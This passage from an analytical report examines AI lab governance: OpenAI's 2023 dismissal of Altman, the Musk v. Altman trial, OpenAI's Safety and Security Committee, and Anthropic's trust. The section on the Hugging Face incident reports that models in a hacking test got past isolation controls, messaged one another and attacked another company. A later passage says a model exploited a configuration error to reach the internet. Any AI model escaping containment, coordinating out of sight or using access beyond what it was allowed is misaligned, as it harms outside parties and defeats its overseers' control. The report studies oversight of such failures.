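Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) said he had been dismissed because he was not "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. The directors had given investors, staff and Microsoft no time to prepare.

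Sutskever said that on Saturday the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the two companies and put Anthropic's people in charge. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever also said that OpenAI's executives warned in a meeting that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray its mission. He said Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission.

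Toner's answer is defensible as a statement of a director's duty. The 2019 papers put the mission above everyone's investment, and an AI company could conceivably be so dangerous that closing it would serve humanity. But Toner was speaking to people who had built the company, and the directors had not shown the staff that OpenAI posed such a danger.

The directors kept looking for someone else to run OpenAI. On Sunday they publicly stood by their decision to dismiss Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft, which had promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered to hire OpenAI's other employees. On Monday about 700 of them signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman,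 and the number soon passed 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after the announcement of Altman's dismissal, which he had voted for. He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

By Tuesday the directors had agreed to rehire Altman. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits the reversal to Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Each made the other's threat believable. Employees who quit with nowhere to go would have risked their careers and perhaps their shares, but Microsoft had offered them jobs together. Although Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not overrule it, it could make it easy for everyone to leave.

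Employees' financial interests added to the pressure. OpenAI's valuation was above $80 billion before the dismissal, and its staff held valuable equity, as TIME noted. A pending sale would have let employees cash in some of their shares, and the company's collapse would have put that sale at risk. The 2019 rules kept most directors from having a stake but did not restrict the stakes of employees, whom the directors needed to keep. The letter does not show how many employees signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because the board had not explained itself.

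Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, but she then texted him that she hoped Nadella could help undo his removal. She testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much she had influenced the decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize how much the outcome depended on her.

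OpenAI announced an initial board of three: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Summers, a Harvard economics professor and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Board advisers interviewed for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) thought the new group was too small and needed people who understood AI better. In 2024 the board added an anonymous hotline for staff to report wrongdoing, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and several new committees. The hotline deals with one weakness of the old arrangement, under which the directors learned of the managers' complaints only because Sutskever and Murati chose to talk.

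### What the expert and the jury decided

Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain what a nonprofit's board should do. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that the board oversees the people who run the organisation and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The lawyers then asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He said it was equally unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

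Schizer's opinion is only as reliable as its assumptions, and Sutskever's answers show how uncertain the GPT-4 Turbo story was. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need such knowledge to judge a board's responsibilities. He has a point, since a person can see without technical knowledge that a board needs truthful reports, but judging whether a particular review was good enough would require it.

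Schizer also criticised transactions with Microsoft and other investors in 2023 and 2025, in which he thought the nonprofit had given up value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI called its own governance expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, who testified that the nonprofit had gained from having a for-profit arm. Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, told the jury that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

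On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI, on the grounds that Musk had sued after the legal deadline of two to three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not decide whether Altman misled the directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. It would not have had to decide either question even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims concerned the charity's assets and who had profited from them.

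### Inexperience, missing information or weak power

People looking back on the dismissal tend to blame directors who did not know how to run a board, a chief executive who withheld information from them, or legal power that had little effect in practice. Judged against the four conditions of oversight (learning, understanding, willingness and lasting power), each explanation fits a different part of the record.

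The testimony about ChatGPT and the safety reviews suggests that the board failed to learn what was happening at the company. By Sutskever's account, a majority of the board was still friendly to Altman a year before the dismissal, about when ChatGPT came out. If so, the theory that a chief executive tells a tough board less does not explain the failure, because a friendly board was told no more than a hostile one would have been. The directors eventually learned a good deal from two executives who bypassed Altman.

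Sutskever said that the process was rushed and blamed this on the board being "inexperienced" in board matters. When he said this, he had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers. WilmerHale's findings still support him. The directors checked little of the memo, never heard Altman's side and did not foresee that removing him would destabilise the company. These were gaps in their understanding of the company and its people, which Toner's knowledge of AI policy could not fill and D'Angelo's experience as a chief executive evidently did not fill either.

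All three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman, a successful chief executive at a company worth tens of billions of dollars, and so did an executive with shares. The vote is stronger evidence than any survey could provide that people without equity will sometimes use their power. It is weaker evidence that they would halt a dangerous model, because that wasn't the decision before them. Delaying such a model by two months might have angered the staff and Microsoft far less than losing Altman did, or the directors might never have heard about the model.

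In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he added that the same board had also rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors had acted within their legal power and nobody overruled them, but by Tuesday they were choosing between bringing Altman back and being left with almost no staff.

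The three explanations are also connected. Sutskever testified that he kept his memo from Altman because he feared Altman would learn of the board's discussions and "find a way to make them disappear". Directors who distrust a chief executive that much have a reason to work quickly and in secret. But secrecy made it hard for the board to question Kwon and the other managers named in the memo, or to find out whether staff would support its decision. The board then had little evidence to present to 700 angry employees, and it presented hardly any of it. More experienced directors might have handled this better, perhaps by securing Murati's public support before the vote or by publishing two or three solid examples. It is unclear whether that would have been enough to counter Microsoft's offer.

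The OpenAI case shows that directors can dismiss the head of a leading AI lab against the financial interests of nearly everyone around them, and that a charter giving them this right does not ensure that the decision lasts. A single case can't show how often either would happen elsewhere. It also provides very little evidence about academics, because the only one on the board voted the same way as a chief executive, an entrepreneur and a scientist with shares in the company.

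## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

The directors who took over after Altman's return needed a way to learn about a dangerous model in time, a problem the old board had failed to solve. In 2024 they set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors that oversees safety across OpenAI and can require the company to hold back a model. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, has chaired it since September 2024. The committee is the closest real example of an academic leading safety oversight at an AI lab, but most of its work is confidential.

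### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next major model. Four directors were named to lead it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's technical leaders also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so six of the nine original members worked for OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, became the tenth member in June. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

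This committee knew a great deal about the models, unlike the 2023 board. But the chief executive was helping to check his own decisions, which Fama and Jensen had warned against.

As a result of the committee's review, Altman stepped down from it in September 2024 and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new arrangement, in which executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

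OpenAI's managers make the first decision about a model under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body whose independence Caputo questioned, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the committee oversees their decisions. By the time a case reaches Kolter, managers have presumably tested the model and settled on a position.

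### What California and Delaware made OpenAI promise

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the committee's hold over the company. The for-profit business would have run itself, and the nonprofit would have funded work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. California's office spent a year and a half on the case, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both states let the restructuring go ahead in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments made to California, several of which concern the committee.

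On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission and must ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", rather than balancing profit and public purpose as they usually do. This rule applies to both the committee's members and the company's own board when it deals with safety. If a month's delay would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, directors may not count that loss as a reason against the delay.

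The protection this offers depends on how directors interpret OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to release a risky model can argue that humanity gains from having it sooner. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including safe development. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, says that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement as part of the restructuring.

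The committee belongs to the nonprofit, but the company builds the models, so the committee needs a legal way to bind the company. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit and the company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company would break that contract if it ignored the committee. California's attorney general must receive a copy of the contract. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public, so outsiders can't tell whether "safety and security" covers, for example, starting a large training run or signing a contract with the military.

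The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Expertise could matter most here, because a chair who thinks the testers did not try hard enough can stop the release without showing that anyone broke a rule. The clause mentions releases but not training. Since the committee's general remit covers model development as well as deployment, it may be able to demand safeguards during training too, but it is unclear whether it could order a training run to stop.

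The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything those directors regularly receive, plus anything extra they get about safety. He can't vote there, but in exchange he owes no duty to the company's shareholders and they can't remove him. This is an advantage because shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, as the coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The coalition campaigned against the original restructuring plan.

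However, the clause entitles Kolter only to what other directors hear, so if executives don't tell the company's board about a worrying test, they don't have to tell him under this clause. He would have to rely on the committee's own briefings, or on the clause requiring the company to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the employees, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

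Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*), but they also allowed someone outside OpenAI to enforce those powers. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, neither side can end the memorandum alone, and OpenAI must notify the state before making any material change to the committee's authority. Replacing the chair might not count as a material change. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not say how long he should stay.

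### The same people on two boards

Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If that board neglected safety, they would have to remove themselves from it. They would also be judging their own work when they assessed whether the company had given the nonprofit enough staff.

OpenAI defends the overlap on the grounds that it avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. The argument has some weight. Directors who attend the company's meetings learn about its products, finances and people, and a separate board of outsiders might end up as poorly informed as Toner and McCauley were.

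Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could keep the two roles separate. They must consider only the mission when deciding on safety, but may be discussing revenue with the same colleagues an hour later. The coalition argued that if directors came to feel loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them would mean very little. It also worried that the nonprofit's warrant, a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, rewards speed. The mission-only rule forbids directors to weigh that reward for its own sake, but a director could still argue that a richer charity would do more good.

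The agreements include two modest remedies. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance chief helps provide it. Within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit's board also had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked what else would protect the nonprofit's independence.

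At the time of the agreements, all the committee's members except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If those three members disagreed with him about a release, they would outvote him. They also had duties to the shareholders on matters other than safety and security.

### Two formal delays

In that interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. Six months later, he had to answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, testifying on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that those requests had also delayed models. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony from the trial transcript in a report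 on OpenAI's first year under the agreements.

This is the best evidence from any AI lab that a committee of outside directors can change when a model is released. In the two formal cases, the committee apparently met all four conditions of oversight, including lasting power, which the 2023 board lacked. But delaying a release is a much smaller demand than replacing the chief executive, which the 2023 board attempted.

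The testimony gives too little detail to judge how much safety improved. Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. A lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. Outsiders also do not know which models, if any, the committee approved when it should have delayed them, and those matter as much as the two it did delay. Kolter was also describing his own committee, in a trial where OpenAI was defending its record.

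The informal delays may be better evidence of what an academic adds, since they resemble peer review and Kolter has the training to know which data to ask for. They are suggestive at best, because any of the other members in that period (a general, a lawyer and a technology executive) could have asked for more evidence, and the testimony does not distinguish their questions from his.

### The Hugging Face incident

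Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. They got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stressed that nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face.

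The important question for oversight is who knew what before the attack. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's own reports and news coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 12 May | AI agents that were supposed to be working separately leave messages for one another | One team noticed in May but did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to the hacking test | The responders, who advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
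| 4 to 7 July | The agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | The staff involved in the repair and the tests |
| July | The agents spend a weekend attacking Hugging Face | Nobody realised for about a week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an attack | OpenAI then traces it to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Everyone |

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the events of May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any role before the attack, and asked OpenAI to say whether it had. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. In September, the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026) said that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

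The committee may have heard about the warning signs and let the tests continue, which would mean its members failed to understand the danger or to act on it. It seems more likely that the committee heard nothing and so had no chance to use its expertise. The staff closest to the tests did not see how serious the signs were, so they had little reason to report them upwards.

If nobody told the committee, the failure began below the board, and a committee of five professors would have done no better. The committee's design also has a weakness, because its clearest power is to stop a release and these models did their damage during testing, before any release decision was due.

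Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, arguing that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. This is a fair criticism of the company's care, but it does not show that any director put profit first. The coalition acknowledged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Either inquiry could establish when the committee learned of the attack.

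The coalition also complained about OpenAI's handling of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to add safeguards for the most dangerous class of models before building one. By September 2026 it had not updated the document for 17 months, although it had already judged that a new model, Astra, belonged in that class for hacking. In 2024 OpenAI had said that the committee would approve its framework for launches. If it meant the Preparedness Framework, the committee shares the blame for letting it go out of date.

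### Pauses, a shelved model and three dismissals

OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times after the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked new safeguards and a slower pace to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence about Astra. In September the company paused training after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described in October how the company had strengthened its containment before resuming. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a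 model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests.

It is unclear whether the committee asked for any of these steps, approved them or heard about them afterwards. A pause could come from a firm committee, cautious managers or executives who fear regulators, and outsiders could not tell which. According to 凤凰网, the committee had the final say over the release of Astra in early September, so it presumably accepted the safeguards that OpenAI had put together for Astra that summer.

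OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Reviewing models earlier would help with the weakness that the Hugging Face incident exposed. How much this helps the committee depends on whether it sees the results while a model is still in the laboratory.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this in a letter addressed to the committee, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outside safety groups within the norms of the time. Korbak had been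 the technical contact for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in the Hugging Face investigation.

Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals. The claim that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns matters more for the committee, because those colleagues are the most likely to notice what a briefing leaves out. The letter asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and write down how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI has since acted on the first request. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These organisations could give the committee information that managers do not control, provided their findings reach it.

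### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano took a seat on the committee when he joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. He said he accepted because he thinks AI may soon automate AI research and improve so quickly that people permanently lose control of it, a risk he put at 4% within a year. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

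Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations in his advisory role at the US government's AI testing centre, according to the OpenAI Foundation. This keeps an OpenAI director from judging OpenAI or its rivals on the government's behalf, but the government also loses an experienced evaluator for that work.

*OpenAI Report Card* called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum. It came about six weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director, during an uproar over safety, and the report card suggested it was a public relations move. The timing does look convenient, but a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to choose someone who says publicly that it is not on track. The Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano's record fits that description.

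Delaware required two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano is clearly the second. But California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. On that reading, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the company's board. The report card, though critical of OpenAI, accepted that Christiano met the requirement.

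His arrival changes the committee more than the board. If the other members have stayed the same, two of the five now have no duties to the company's shareholders. Both can also understand a technical evaluation without help, so Kolter no longer has to persuade the three non-specialists alone.

### Part-time directors without their own staff

Even two experts have limited time. Kolter runs a university department, and the other members have their own careers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so any director who wanted to know what had happened would have needed someone else to read and summarize them.

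Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that the company does the research "and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. The coalition may have read too much into an answer about research, but the answer is hard to reconcile with the powers that OpenAI had promised the committee seven months earlier.

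The committee draws on OpenAI's own safety staff, with whom it has had regular contact since 2024. These staff answer to the company's executives, and their teams can change without the committee's consent. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. The report card nevertheless lists the team as one of four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved.

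Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, later a co-author of the coalition's report, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff. The critics have the stronger argument. The agreements already entitle the nonprofit to people and resources at the company's expense, and a few engineers who reported to Kolter would cost OpenAI almost nothing by its standards. If the committee already has such help, OpenAI could end the dispute by disclosing how many people work for the committee.

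The obvious place for OpenAI to describe the committee's work is the public report on progress towards its mission, which it must publish at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and the coalition had found none when it checked in September. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and how it had learned of the summer's incidents. The memorandum requires none of this detail, so OpenAI could arguably meet its obligation without mentioning the committee.

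## Anthropic's trust and Alphabet's board

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) own no stake in the company and elect most of its directors. Unlike Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI, they cannot vote to hold back a model, because the trust leaves decisions about models to Anthropic's directors and executives. By contrast, the two scientists on the board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, vote on all board matters but are paid partly in stock.

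### Who the trustees are

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 with five trustees, whom its founders helped choose. Christiano, one of the trustees, left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. The others were Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, and the heads of three charitable organisations: Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah, who now chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five still serving.

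Three newer trustees serve with him, and the fifth seat is empty. Fontaine's background is in national security. Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, was an academic economist for more than two decades before running the Federal Reserve and is now at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Stubbs, the Harvard physicist, joined in October. Bernanke and Stubbs, half of the current trustees, have had academic careers, but neither studied AI.

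The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, an account of the final prospectus for the company's share offering. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the choice was made "in consultation with the company". Neither the founders nor the investors vote on trustees, which makes it hard for either group to fill the trust with allies. Trustees can serve any number of terms, but each lasts only a year, so one who displeases the others could lose their seat within months. Caputo wanted labs to imitate the 14-year terms of Federal Reserve governors, which give far more security.

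Trustees are paid only for their time and service. They may not hold shares in Anthropic, but this ban doesn't stop them from taking a job there later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reported. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic while overseeing it. Still, a trustee who wants such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives, and the salary could easily be worth more than a small shareholding. Anthropic could largely fix this by making trustees wait two or three years before working for the company.

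Stubbs has a weaker tie. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped it get access to several companies' models, including Claude. He left that role weeks before joining the trust but remains on the faculty's AI committee. If the committee has to choose between Claude and a rival, he will presumably need to recuse himself.

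### What the trust could do about a dangerous model

Suppose the trustees believed that a new Claude model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that Anthropic was about to release it anyway.

The trustees would need to hear about a decision in time to respond. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 explanation of the trust's original design, describes a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. That right covers the transfer of a capable model, but it is not clear that it covers an ordinary release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, filled part of this gap. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decided whether a model with dangerous abilities could go ahead, then had to share the decision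 and the evidence with the board and the trust before acting on it. OpenAI's directors had no equally reliable way to get such information in 2023. But Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, and under this version the trustees got their evidence from executives who had already made the decision.

If the trustees knew about a planned model release, they could advise Dario Amodei to wait, but he could release the model anyway because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic states this explicitly in its registration statement, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

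The trustees could then take the matter to the directors, a majority of whom could order a delay. It is less clear that the directors would expect to make that decision. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on a risky release. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, names the committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's directors would have the legal authority to order a delay, but they might first have to argue with the executives about whether the decision was the board's.

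If the directors refused to act, the trustees could start replacing them. This is the trust's main power, but it is badly suited to an emergency. The trustees would have to find several people willing to join a board during a fight with the founders, and the new directors would have to learn enough about the model to vote on it. This would take longer than releasing a model, which a company can do in an afternoon. The threat of replacement is probably more useful than replacement itself, since directors who know the trust can remove them have a reason to take its advice seriously.

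### Before and after the share offering

Anthropic's trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board later grew to seven directors, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of them.

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to protect its founders from outside shareholders by giving the founders extra votes for the first time. The new rules took effect with the share offering in November.

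| | Before the offering | After the offering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust | Elects four of seven directors | Elects four of seven, but a board committee can contest one of them |
| The other three directors | Common shareholders elect two and preferred shareholders one | A general shareholder vote elects all three |
| The seven founders | No extra votes | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Employees | No special vote | Decide the contested seat if the committee asks them to |
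| Ending the trust without its consent | Terms not public | 85% of ordinary shareholders must agree |

The founders' votes come from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven of them own together. Lichtenberg (2026) described its terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share earns no money, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, and if they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Until then, a founder could give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and keep the same say, which matters because each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

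Anthropic warns in its filing that buyers of its Class A shares, the only kind on sale to the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, and their shares carry no general vote. This is mostly good for safety, because investors who want a model out quickly can't vote to replace directors who delay it. It also means that only the founders and the trust choose directors.

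The founders can't outvote the trust on its own seats, but Mowshowitz said they can overrule it with the employees' help. The trust must designate one of its four directors, and if it wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a staff vote. 凤凰网 described this rule in October, summarising a TechCrunch report.

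The veto covers only one of the seven seats, but that seat gives the trust its majority. Without it, the trust and the founders have three directors each. If the designated director sided with the founders and voted to release a model that the trust's other directors wanted to delay, the trust could try to remove that director. But if the committee objected and the staff agreed, the director would stay and the release would go ahead by four votes to three.

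Much then depends on the employees. Those who own shares would lose money from a long delay, though some of them would also understand the danger better than any director. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote, and they got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff can now vote, which would do less damage to the company, but they could still threaten to leave over a decision on which they have no vote.

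Shareholders will find it much harder to abolish the trust. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own about a tenth of the company, so a proposal that needs 85% support would be unlikely to pass without some of their votes. That protection will weaken as they give their shares away. The trust could also dissolve itself with the board's approval. If it still exists when too few founders remain to keep the Class F share, it will continue to choose the majority of the board, and public shareholders will choose the rest.

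### Four appointments and an empty seat

The trust chose Jay Kreps as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Chris Liddell followed in February 2026, and loops inferred that the trust chose him too, because no other seat was open. The trust gained its majority on 14 April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, and lost it on 22 May, when Kreps stepped down.

The seat was still empty in late October, five months later, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Electing directors is the trust's main power, so the delay is hard to excuse. The trustees let the board stay evenly split, which the trust was supposed to prevent, while Anthropic was rewriting the rules on who controls the company. They may have had innocent reasons, such as waiting for the new charter or struggling to find someone suitable without a conflict of interest. They were also short-handed, with only three of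 five seats filled between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's arrival.

There is no public record of the trust intervening on safety, whether by delaying a model, demanding a safeguard or removing a director. It may have done a good deal in private, since advice that a chief executive follows leaves no public trace. Outsiders learned of the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested only because Kolter had to testify in court, and no Anthropic trustee has had to do so.

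The trust's appointments are therefore the best evidence of what it wants. It has picked experienced executives, none of whom are academics or come from AI safety. Narasimhan may be the most relevant choice, because the head of a drug company is used to holding back a valuable product until trials show that it is safe. But regulators force drug companies to wait for those trials, while Anthropic has to decide largely for itself.

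### A governance body or a safety body

Anthropic justifies the trust mainly by its independence. Trustees who gain nothing from the company's growth can weigh the public's interests against shareholders', and their power over the board gives directors a reason to do the same. This is a sound answer to the main weakness of the public benefit corporation. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no charitable assets that grow with the company's share price.

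Frazier called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. Frazier thought the founders' part in selecting the original trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both may be true, because founders who care about safety will tend to pick trustees who share both that concern and the founders' confidence that Anthropic is the right company to build dangerous technology. Such trustees would probably resist an investor who wanted to cut the safety budget, but they might be slower to conclude that Anthropic itself should stop.

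The trust's membership supports Mowshowitz's complaint that it is not an AI safety body. Anthropic's registration statement says the trust is meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", but the present trustees cover only the last three. Christiano, who was the trust's best-known safety researcher, has gone to oversee OpenAI. The trust has an empty seat, so the trustees could easily appoint another safety researcher.

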